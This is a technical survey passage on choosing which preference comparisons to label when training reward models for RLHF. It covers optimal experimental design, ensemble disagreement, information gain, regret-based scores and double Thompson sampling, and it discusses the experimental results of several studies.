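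### D-optimal and G-optimal design

G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among a given set of predictions, whereas D-optimal design reduces overall uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the first weight has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.04. Comparison A has Δφ = (1, 0), comparison B has Δφ = (0, 10), and both have even odds. A would halve the variance of the first weight and B that of the second, so they tie on the D-optimal score. If the reward model must predict reward gaps for pairs that differ by (1, 0) or (0, 1), the largest variance falls from 4 to 2 after A but stays at 4 after B, so G-optimal design chooses A.

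G-optimal design is closer to the value of information in one respect, because it depends on which predictions the reward model will be used to make. But somebody has to specify those predictions in advance, which is one of the reasons Shen and colleagues give for preferring D-optimal design. G-optimal design also gives a large error the same weight wherever it occurs, even where no plausible error would change which response the policy chooses.

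### What the theorems prove

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. In their example, every prompt has two responses, and the difference in reward between them is the same for every prompt. Δφ is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, for which it is (−½, √3/2). If the random sample misses that prompt and every label favours the better response, the best-fitting weights are nonzero only for the first feature, so the policy picks the worse response to the missed prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens with probability at least 98%.

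The loss on that one prompt is the whole gap, which the proof sets at about 9.2 in this case. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The theorem is about performance on the worst prompt, so it matters when one rare failure could be a disaster. It does not show that random choice performs poorly on average.

Das and colleagues then propose an algorithm that always selects for labeling the pair whose predicted gap has the largest variance. They prove that its loss on the worst prompt shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. The bound grows with √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If reward gaps can reach 3, κ is about 22, and if they can reach 10, it is about 22,000. The second case needs roughly a thousand times as many labels for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the features are known, fixed and bounded, and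 that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model.

In their experiments, they simplified the algorithm by leaving the p(1 − p) weights out of Λ. On film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the simulated labeller, a reward model trained on 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. On dialogues, the policy from the selected data won 60% of comparisons against the policy from random data. However, they had filled more than half of the dialogue training pool with pairs whose rewards differed by less than 1, and they acknowledge that random sampling is more likely to do badly in this setting.

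Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, limit the number of questions instead. Their algorithm receives prompts one at a time and asks for a label only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. Each label reduces the uncertainty in some direction, so with d features the algorithm asks for at most about d²/Δ² labels, however many prompts it receives. Here Δ is the smallest gap between a best response and a worse one, and whoever runs the algorithm has to know it or search for a suitable value. With 4,096 features and Δ = 1, d²/Δ² is about 17 million, before constants and logarithms. Preference datasets for language models are far smaller, so the bound gives no useful estimate for them.

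Their practical version instead uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before training. If the rewards of the two responses are close, the program requests a label. Otherwise, it trains on its own prediction. With 32,000 labels, this method averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with 62,000. But when Ji and colleagues discarded the pairs the model was confident about instead of training on its predictions, the best average was 58.50, with 43,000 labels. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra training on predicted labels, not from choosing better questions. They say their theory does not directly apply to this version.

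### How hard the instance is

These guarantees cover the worst case. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the designs behind them waste labels on easy cases. D- and G-optimal designs depend only on the width of the confidence interval around each reward gap, not its location. If an interval runs from 2 to 6, the left response is clearly better and the pair needs no more labels. An interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is much narrower, but the preferred response is still unknown.

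Zhao and Jun propose scoring each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the absolute value of its estimated gap. They analyse an example with d pairs, each depending on its own feature, where the gap is a small number ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. Choosing pairs by width spreads the labels almost evenly and takes on the order of d/ε² labels to find the better response in every pair, while choosing by the new score takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

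They also give a more elaborate algorithm and prove that the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the best possible, though this factor grows exponentially with the largest reward gap. The algorithm must collect a second label for every comparison it selected in its main phase, because the confidence intervals are valid only for data chosen without looking at earlier answers.

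The objective is debatable. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to a pair with a gap of 0.1, where a wrong choice would lose only 0.1. Judged by the value of information, that is a poor use of labels. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just find the best one. This is reasonable if nobody knows yet how the model will be used. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

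In tests on Anthropic dialogues, the simple score gave higher accuracy than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early on but improved more slowly later. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses, the simple score's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals for the improvements included zero.

### Gradients as features

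All of these results need a fixed list of features. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by using the language model's own gradients. A reward's gradient measures how the reward changes when each parameter changes slightly. For small changes, the reward is approximately linear in the parameters, so the gradient can serve as φ. ActiveDPO replaces Δφ with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' DPO rewards. It selects the pair for which this difference is largest relative to the pairs already chosen, and omits the p(1 − p) weight.

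A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, often billions. Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added parameters, 1–2% of the total, and randomly project the result onto 8,192 dimensions. They also rescale every gradient to unit norm, because the norm depends on the response's length. Scoring a candidate still requires a forward and a backward pass through the language model.

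They tested the method with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarisation and long-form question answering. In each round, the models wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the program selected 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs. ActiveDPO generally achieved a higher average reward than random selection, the method of Das and colleagues, and a heuristic based on predicted reward gaps. The differences between methods tended to be smaller on larger models, and on one task with Llama-2 they had nearly disappeared by the last round.

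Two features of the set-up weaken this evidence. Reward models both labelled the pairs and graded the final responses, so the tests don't measure whether people would prefer them. The other methods also got fresh responses from the improving model in each round, but Das and colleagues' method did not, so its lower scores may partly reflect older data.

Another experiment supports choosing data for a particular model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate parts of a dataset, then trained both versions on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that gave the best results for one version gave the worst for the other. Selecting by a score that doesn't depend on the model would have given both versions the same set.

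### When the features move

Engineers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the weights. Suppose Λ starts as the identity matrix, and two comparisons with even odds have feature differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their labels double the precision of both weights and raise the determinant of Λ to 4. Retraining might then change the features so that both pairs differ by (2, 0). The labels are still correct, but they now triple the precision of the first weight and add nothing to the second, which gives a determinant of 3.

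ActiveDPO recomputes the gradients of past pairs with the current model, which keeps Λ up to date but cannot undo earlier choices. Its theoretical guarantee avoids this problem by assuming an extremely wide network, whose gradients barely change during training. The proof covers fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of the results it relies on has not been established for transformers, the type of network used in language models. Zhao and Jun avoid the problem by freezing the language model and training only the last layer, partly so that shifting features would not confound their comparison.

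Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence that D-optimal selection can tolerate some movement in the features. They trained a small network on fixed outputs from a language model and retrained all of the network's layers after every batch of labels. They compared eight selection methods on three language models, using reward models as simulated labellers. D-optimal selection based on the last layer generally gave the most accurate rankings and the most stable results. It also worked better with smaller batches, which would be expected if outdated features were a problem, although more frequent updates to p could also explain this. Shen and colleagues suspect that the method works because the language model's outputs are already close to linear features, and warn that it depends on those outputs being informative.

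Recomputing does not help if the features miss a distinction that people care about. If the network gives a correct proof and a subtly flawed one the same features, Δφ and the score are both zero, however strongly a mathematician would prefer the correct proof. The program therefore never selects the pair for labeling, even though the label would expose the mistake. Λ describes uncertainty only about the weights on the features, whereas reward models with separately trained layers can differ in the features as well as the weights on them.

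## Disagreement among models as a substitute for information gain

The exact posterior of a neural reward model is intractable, so researchers usually train a few models on the same labels and ask people about the pairs on which those models disagree. Zhou and Biyik call this the most common way to select queries by uncertainty. It works only if the models disagree on pairs whose answers cannot be inferred from the existing labels.

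### From committees to ensembles

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the idea for binary classifiers. The algorithm draws each committee member at random from the classifiers that fit every label so far. It then searches for an input that half the members classify as positive and half as negative, queries its label, and draws a new committee.

Information gain is the justification for querying inputs on which a committee of classifiers disagrees. If labels are never wrong and one of the candidate classifiers is exactly right, each label rules out every candidate that contradicts it. When an input divides the remaining candidates evenly, either label rules out half of them, which yields the maximum of one bit. For most models, nobody can calculate what share of the candidates lies on each side, but the committee's vote gives an estimate.

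Seung and colleagues' simplest example is a game in which one player guesses a number between 0 and 1 and the other replies "higher" or "lower". Twenty guesses, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to about a millionth of the original. After 20 random guesses, the range is still about 9% of the original on average, because most guesses land outside the remaining range. For perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, they calculated that the error eventually falls exponentially with the number of labels when a committee chooses the queries, but only in inverse proportion to that number when the inputs are random. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that the error falls exponentially whenever a committee of two keeps gaining at least some fixed amount of information per query.

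However, a committee of two did hardly better than choosing inputs at random while the perceptron still had few labels relative to its number of weights. Neural reward models usually have far fewer labels than weights, so the exponential result may not carry over to them. Queries also become harder to find as the committee improves, because the algorithm screens random inputs until the members disagree on one. Once the members err on 1% of inputs, this takes on the order of a hundred tries.

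Christiano and colleagues used a version of this idea for simulated robots and Atari games. They trained three networks, each on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so each network missed about 37% of the labels. The program gathered ten times as many pairs of clips as people would judge, computed each network's prediction for every pair, and sent people the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance.

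To test the rule, they used simulated labellers to compare selected queries with random ones on the robot tasks (700 labels, five runs each) and the Atari games (5,500 labels, mostly three runs each). Selection made the results worse on some tasks, though Gleave and Irving count an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. One possible reason for the failures is the small size of the ensemble. If three networks vote on a pair, the result is either unanimous or two to one, so every disputed pair gets the same score.

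How much behaviour each query shows may matter more than which clips are chosen. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons of longer clips much more helpful per clip, though less helpful per frame. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, found that picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than necessary gave a modest gain over random choice, while the amount of behaviour in each query made a much bigger difference.

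### What counts as disagreement

Researchers measure disagreement in several ways. Write p_i for the probability that member i gives to the answer "left", p̄ for the average over the M members, and v_j for the share of members that vote for option j. Then

prediction variance = (1/M) Σ_i (p_i − p̄)²

vote entropy = −Σ_j v_j log₂ v_j

mean divergence = (1/M) Σ_i [p_i log₂(p_i / p̄) + (1 − p_i) log₂((1 − p_i) / (1 − p̄))]

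Prediction variance is computed from the members' probabilities, while vote entropy uses only which option each member thinks more likely. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses the variance of the votes instead of their entropy. This variance is v(1 − v), where v is the fraction of members voting for one of the two options, and it ranks comparisons in the same order as vote entropy.

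scikit-activeml's *Query-by-Committee (QBC) with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* explains that mean divergence averages how far each member's prediction diverges from that of the whole committee. Expanding the logarithms shows that this equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. That difference is the sampled formula for expected information gain, so ranking queries by mean divergence already ranks them by estimated information gain.

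Uncertainty sampling needs only one model. It picks the query whose predicted probability p̄ is closest to 50%, or equivalently the one with the highest entropy. The table compares these scores for four queries and an ensemble of four models.

| Query | Predicted probabilities of "left" | Entropy of the average (bits) | Vote entropy (bits) | Prediction variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
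| Sharp split | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.71 |
| Mild split | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Coin toss | 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Lone dissenter | 0, 0, 0, 0.35 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.19 |

Uncertainty sampling gives the coin-toss query the highest possible score, although all four members predict that the answer is nearly random. Vote entropy also overrates this query, because it counts each member's likelier answer and ignores how close the probabilities are. It gives the lone-dissenter query a score of zero, since even the fourth member assigns "right" the higher probability.

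Variance and information gain both reject the coin toss, but they disagree about the mild split and the lone dissenter. When the predictions lie close together,

information gain ≈ variance / (2 ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄))

so a given spread counts for more when the average is near 0 or 1. After the mild split, either answer changes the odds between the two camps only to seven to three. An answer of "left" from the person in the last row would rule out three of the four members altogether.

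Neither order is always right, because disagreement about answers does not measure how much is at stake in the choice of behaviour. Suppose members with the same prediction also share a best behaviour, which is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mild split then has a value of information of 0.20, because either answer raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 70%. The lone dissenter's query is worth only 0.09, because the agent already has a 75% chance of being right and would change its behaviour only after a "left", which has a probability of 8.75%. Variance therefore ranks these two queries correctly and information gain does not. But if the right behaviour under the dissenter's reward function were worth 3, that query would be worth 0.26 and the correct order would be reversed.

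### Where the sampled models come from

All of these scores need a set of plausible reward models, and there are several ways to produce one.

The most direct way to get models to compare is to train an ensemble of networks independently, each from different random starting weights. Each network requires its own training run, so ensembles are usually small. Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step and continues to do so during prediction, where each random pattern acts as a separate model.

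Other methods put a probability distribution around a single trained network. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the trained weights using the curvature of the log-probability there, which is similar to the matrix Λ in optimal design. Last-layer methods sample only the weights of the last layer, for instance with a random walk, and keep the rest fixed. Both can generate any number of models after training.

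Language models are so large that engineers often share most of the network between ensemble members. They attach many small output networks, called heads, to one pretrained model. The large model then has to run only once for each text, but all the heads use the same features.

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF is based on the Kalman filter, which keeps a Gaussian estimate of unknown quantities and updates it after each noisy measurement. Here the unknowns are the network's weights and the measurements are labels. The Kalman filter is designed for measurements that depend linearly on the unknowns, so PreferenceEKF replaces the Bradley–Terry probability with a linear approximation around the current estimate.

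A Gaussian over 5,000 weights would need a covariance matrix with 25 million entries. To avoid this, the program first trains the network in the ordinary way on eight labels and saves 200 intermediate versions of the weights. It then finds 200 directions that capture how those versions differ, and represents every plausible network as the last saved version plus some combination of these directions, so the covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. Each new label requires one quick update, with no retraining on earlier labels.

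A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent two rival explanations of the labels with nothing plausible in between. If the assumed noise levels are badly set, the network either overfits the first few labels or barely learns.

### Five posteriors on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik's comparison of selection scores covered five of these representations. Its 12 tasks came from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories for simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. The program chose its 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A simulated labeller answered using the Bradley–Terry model and picked the worse trajectory roughly 5–15% of the time. As the labels came in, Zhou and Biyik measured how well each reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other queries.

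The table covers selection by information gain, the only score that compared favourably with random choice for all five. It gives the advantage over random choice as a difference in normalised area under the learning curve, with a one-sided p-value.

| Representation | Advantage of selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
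| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Kalman filter in a subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The independent networks gained most from selection, but when both methods used selected queries, they still scored 0.05 below the Kalman filter, which gained only 0.01 from selection. By these figures, the Kalman filter with random queries would still score about 0.04 higher than the independent networks with selected ones, so how the reward model learned from its labels mattered more than which labels it got. The number of sampled models does not explain the lead, because the Kalman filter still did best when every method used five.

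The Kalman filter was also faster. A run with selected queries took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the ensemble's time, whereas last-layer sampling took 13 hours. This comparison favours the Kalman filter because the other methods retrained on all the labels after every answer. But when Zhou and Biyik gave all methods the same computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace versions failed to learn.

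When the score was disagreement or uncertainty sampling, selection no longer beat random choice for the Kalman filter or last-layer sampling, the two methods that learned best. The disagreement score counts the models' votes, so it can't distinguish models that confidently disagree from models that are each nearly indifferent. This plausibly explains the poor result, since the simulated labeller often made mistakes on close pairs.

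Shin and colleagues got a different ranking when they compared votes with information gain on five D4RL tasks, judging each by the return of the resulting policy. Votes from an ensemble beat random queries on four of the five tasks, and information gain from the same ensemble did so on three. On a traffic simulation, random queries did best. The simulated labeller always preferred the trajectory with the higher return, so its labels had no errors. Seung and colleagues also assumed labels without errors, and under that assumption a query that splits the vote evenly is the most informative. But each of Shin and colleagues' results averages only three runs, so the difference between votes and information gain may be due to chance.

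Dropout did poorly in both studies. In Shin and colleagues' study, it did worse than random choice in nine of ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. On the larger maze, the policy reached 72% of the attainable improvement with random queries but only 53% and 44% with queries chosen by the two dropout scores. Choosing queries using a bad estimate of the posterior can therefore be worse than choosing them at random.

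Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the rewards from each method, using only the recorded trajectories. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted labels, but the policies performed about equally well, either matching those trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse.

The choice of tasks may partly explain this. Shin and colleagues found that the reward hardly matters for many D4RL datasets, because the training algorithm largely imitates the recorded behaviour. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a policy trained with a constant reward scored 1,193, compared with 1,152 for one trained with the true reward. Mazes are an exception, and on one of them the scores were 31 with the constant reward and 135 with the true reward. Zhou and Biyik used a different training algorithm and included several mazes, so insensitive tasks cannot fully explain their result. In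 their experiments, at least, the extra information about the reward did little to improve behaviour.

Zhou and Biyik also tried real labels from a crowdsourced dataset. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with selected queries than with random ones. They suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which would make a posterior over one shared reward function the wrong model.

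### An ensemble of near-copies

In the best-known failure of disagreement, Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble of reward models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each member, they copied a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, attached a new last layer with random weights, and fine-tuned the entire network. They used a random half of the labels for each member, counting each label twice.

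At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random from a set of about 93,000 and requested the label for one, up to a total of 4,096. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing it:

- Uncertainty sampling took the comparison whose predicted answer was closest to 50%.
- Thompson sampling picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward.
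- The variance rule took the comparison with the highest prediction variance.

None of them did significantly better than random choice over five runs each. The result was the same after 1,024 labels and when the reward models were tested on summaries of news articles.

One proposed explanation for uncertainty sampling's poor results is aleatoric uncertainty. If it varies a lot between pairs of summaries, the most uncertain comparisons are mostly ones where the human's choice is close to random. But selecting by prediction variance is supposed to avoid those comparisons, and it did no better.

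That result had several possible explanations: the ensemble's uncertainty estimates could be poor, the rule for choosing comparisons from those estimates could be flawed, or all the comparisons could be about equally informative. To distinguish between these, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full set of human labels and used its predictions as the true answer probabilities for a simulated labeller. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with answers sampled from this labeller. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could check whether ensemble members disagreed more on the comparisons that the ensemble got wrong.

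Disagreement predicted error only slightly. The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so even in the best case disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Larger language models did a little better. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated: when it gave an answer a probability of 70%, people chose that answer about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore estimate accurately how often it errs even if its disagreement is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

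Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. They all started from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labels did not move them far apart. If the pretrained model barely distinguishes two summaries, all the fine-tuned copies will probably fail to distinguish them too, so there will be no disagreement to prompt a query.

If Gleave and Irving are right, fine-tuning a pretrained model conflicts with choosing queries by ensemble disagreement, though both are meant to save labels. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also makes the ensemble members agree. Gleave and Irving propose training several smaller language models from scratch, and note that ensembles with thousands of members might also work if the correlation keeps rising. They tested neither idea, so their diagnosis remains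 a conjecture.

Selection also had little room to improve accuracy in this experiment, because even after training on the whole dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 62% of the test comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random choice may be unusually strong on such a narrow task, and that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative than those already in the dataset.

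### Sending only disputed prompts to the labeller

More recent work has had better results with language models by using disagreement to decide which prompts need a label. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) puts 20 small heads on one pretrained encoder. During training, it penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, which keeps the heads different from one another.

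In each round, the language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts, and every head votes for the response it rates highest. The program calculates the vote entropy for each prompt and sets the threshold that best separates high entropies from low ones. For a prompt above the threshold, it takes the top-rated response of a randomly chosen head, pairs it with the response whose relative reward the heads disagree about most, and requests a label. For the other prompts, the program labels a pair itself using the heads' average prediction, and discards pairs for which that prediction is close to 50%. The language model trains on both kinds of labels, but the heads train only on the requested ones, so they never learn from their own predictions.

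Disagreement among reward heads about which of 20 responses is best is a closer proxy for the value of information than disagreement about which of a random pair is better. If the heads all score the same response highest, the first measure registers no disagreement even when they rank the bad responses differently, and the ranking of bad responses seldom affects what the language model should do.

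Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three alternatives. Online DPO and COPO both request a label for every prompt, and COPO also gives the language model a bonus for unfamiliar responses. Like AERO, the earlier method SEA uses an ensemble's own labels for some prompts, but it does not choose those prompts by disagreement. The table shows the final win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of requested labels in brackets. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a fixed reference response, and a correction removes the advantage of longer responses.

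| Language model | Before training | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 38.9% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO needed 30–40% fewer labels than SEA and did at least as well, although only its lead on Qwen is larger than the noise between runs. On a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, the 8B model was no better after training with AERO than before (17.2% and 17.0%, after a correction for style), and online DPO did no better either. AERO also takes more computation. For the smallest model, it used about 160 GPU-hours over three runs, compared with 67 for online DPO, mostly because it generates ten times as many responses.

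The most informative experiment compared AERO with a control that sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but picked them at random. Averaged over three runs, AERO's win rate was higher at every number of labels tested. Disagreement therefore identified prompts on which a label was more useful, which Gleave and Irving's ensemble had failed to do.

AERO's automatic threshold did poorly at choosing how many prompts to send. It used about 27,000 labels and reached a final win rate of 64–65% against the original model. In single runs with a fixed share, sending 15% of prompts gave 66.2% with 10,400 labels, and sending 65% gave 66.8% with 39,800 labels, a gain of less than one percentage point for nearly four times as many labels. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is a statistical criterion, not one based on decision theory. It finds a gap in the scores but does not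 take into account whether one more label is worth its cost.

A simulated labeller, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, supplied all of these labels and also judged the win rates in the random-choice control and the fixed-share tests. It always gives the same answer to the same pair, so its labels have none of the aleatoric noise that Gleave and Irving blame for the failure of uncertainty sampling. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with noisy or human feedback to future work. Until someone runs them, it is unclear how much of AERO's success is due to better ensembles and how much to noise-free labels.

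AERO does not remove the problem of shared blind spots either, because all 20 heads depend on the same encoder. In a separate run, Singhal and colleagues requested labels for 6,381 pairs that the program would normally have labelled itself, without a human check. The heads largely agreed about the best response on these pairs, and the program had picked the comparison it was most confident about, but the labeller contradicted the program's label 23.6% of the time.

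## Scores aimed at good behaviour instead of an accurate reward

In the example with four reward functions, queries 1 and 2 tie on expected information gain, although only query 1 helps the agent choose between behaviours A and B. Researchers have proposed several scores that count only the distinctions that affect behaviour. Most of these scores cover only a short list of options that might be best, to avoid the training runs needed to compute the exact value of information.

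### The best shortlist is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier showed in 2010 that, for a recommender system, finding the best comparison is the same problem as finding the best shortlist. Suppose a program offers two items, a and b, and the person takes the better one. With r for the uncertain reward function,

shortlist value = E_r[max(r(a), r(b))]

Now suppose the program instead asks the person to compare a and b, then recommends one item from the whole catalogue. If people never err, this question is worth at least as much as the shortlist, because after the answer "a" the program can recommend a or something better, and likewise for b. Let a′ and b′ be the items it would recommend after the answers "a" and "b". A shortlist of a′ and b′ is worth at least as much as the question, because the person can choose between them instead of getting whichever one the program recommends.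 So no question is worth more than the best shortlist, and comparing the two items on that shortlist is an optimal question.

This removes the maximum over all behaviours from inside the average over answers, so the program only has to take the larger of two rewards under each sampled function and average the results.

The result is slightly weaker when people answer wrongly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person facing a reward gap of z picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + e^z). The expected loss is therefore z/(1 + e^z), which never exceeds 0.28, so the comparison from the best shortlist is always within 0.28 of the best possible question. A bigger obstacle for robotics is that the catalogue would have to consist of policies, each trained in advance.

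### Regret between plausible reward functions

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, look for two plausible reward functions that would be costly to confuse. They describe preferences by weights on the costs of a robot's path. If P is the best path under weights w_P, and Q is the best path under w_Q, then

score = p(w_P) p(w_Q) [c(P, w_Q)/c(Q, w_Q) + c(Q, w_P)/c(P, w_P)]

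Here p is the posterior probability and c(P, w_Q) is the cost of path P under weights w_Q. If the first ratio is 1.5, a robot that wrongly believed the weights were w_P would choose a path with a cost 50% higher than necessary. The program shows the person paths P and Q for the highest-scoring pair.

Wilde and colleagues illustrate the motivation with 3,000 random sets of weights in a driving simulator. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting path clustered around a few values, because many different weights produce almost the same path.

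Maximising the score exactly is a non-convex problem, which is hard in general, so Wilde and colleagues sample a set of weights, compute the best path for each beforehand and search the pairs. In their simulations, this method learned good behaviour more efficiently than its competitors, and its questions were easier. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for choosing queries, recommends regret for finding the best trajectory and information gain for learning the reward function.

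If two sets of weights have the same best path, each ratio in the formula is 1, not 0, so two very probable sets can outscore two less probable ones that have different best paths. To prevent this, a program has to exclude such pairs or subtract 1 from each ratio. The method also can't ask about a behaviour that is missing from the presampled paths.

### Information about differences in return

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, score queries by how much information they give about which behaviour is best, rather than about the whole reward function. In their example, a robot has time for only four moves and doesn't know which foods a person likes. Two routes are plausibly optimal. Both collect a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, where the routes differ.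 Learning the whole reward function would take four questions instead of two.

The method repeats these steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each, which gives a set of candidate policies.
2. Choose the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query whose answer y gives the most information about that difference.

Write G(π) for the return of policy π, the total reward it is expected to collect. The score in the third step is

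score = H(G(π₁) − G(π₂)) − E_y[H(G(π₁) − G(π₂) | y)]

If the posterior is Gaussian, the calculation is exact and needs no further training. The return of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits. Let d be the difference between the two policies' visit frequencies, Σ the covariance of the rewards, and c the weights that a query puts on the states. With answer noise of variance σ², the query reduces the variance of the return difference by

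(dᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σ²)

A question about the cherry scores zero if the cherry's reward is unrelated to the rewards of the other foods, because both routes collect the cherry and so its entry in d is zero. In the four-function example, the return difference between A and B is +1 under functions 1 and 2 and −1 under functions 3 and 4. Query 1 gives 0.714 bits about this difference and query 2 gives none, so the two queries no longer tie.

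Entropy still doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose one pair of candidate policies has an estimated return difference of 4, with a standard deviation of 2, and another has a difference of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The second step selects the first pair because it is more uncertain. Resolving that uncertainty completely would be worth only 0.017, since the leading policy is almost certainly better, while resolving the uncertainty about the second pair would be worth 0.40.

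Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows the regret after 20 queries, meaning the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Return differences, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
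| Return differences, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Ordinary information gain did no better here than random choice because it spread its queries over the whole corridor. The new method first chose queries about the area near the start and moved on as the policy improved. On the swimming task, it found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. It took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods.

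The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator, the method was only slightly better than information gain. With neural reward models and 1,400 comparisons per task, it learned faster on average across eight standard robot tasks but did worse than random choice on a few. It also took four times as long. Some of the variation probably came from differences between the methods' candidate queries rather than from the score.

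### Information about chosen predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure information about predictions instead of parameters. The designer supplies a set of target inputs on which the model should predict well. For reward learning, these would be comparisons x* with unknown answers y*, and the score of a candidate query with answer y would be

score = E_x*[H(y*) − E_y[H(y* | y)]]

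This requires no policy training. For each target, the program multiplies the probabilities that a sampled reward function gives to the query's answer and the target's answer, then averages the products over the sample to get the joint distribution of the two answers. If the only target has the same answer probabilities as query 1, query 1 scores 0.547 bits and query 2 scores zero.

The score approximates the value of information only as well as the targets represent the decisions ahead. It also gives the same weight to a prediction about two terrible responses as to a prediction about two excellent ones. If the targets are random pairs of responses, many labels may go towards ranking responses that a good policy would never produce.

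### Double Thompson sampling

For language models, researchers usually shrink the decision to one prompt at a time and ask which of several responses is best. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, use double Thompson sampling, which compares two responses that each have some chance of being the best. The steps are:

1. A language model writes 100 responses to a prompt.
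2. The program picks one of ten reward models at random and takes the response it rates highest.
3. It picks again until it finds a reward model with a different favourite. After 30 failed attempts, it takes a random response instead.
4. The labeller compares the two responses.

This amounts to building a shortlist of plausible winners at random, without computing the shortlist's value. Selecting the pair with the highest prediction variance, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax, can instead waste labels on responses already known to be poor.

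For example, suppose responses a and b have rewards of 6 and 5, and responses c and d have rewards of 3 and 0. The program doesn't know the order within either pair, and the two orders are independent. The prediction variance is 0.205 for c against d and 0.053 for a against b, so the variance score selects c and d. The answer is worth nothing because both are worse than a and b. Double Thompson sampling always compares a with b, which is worth 0.23.

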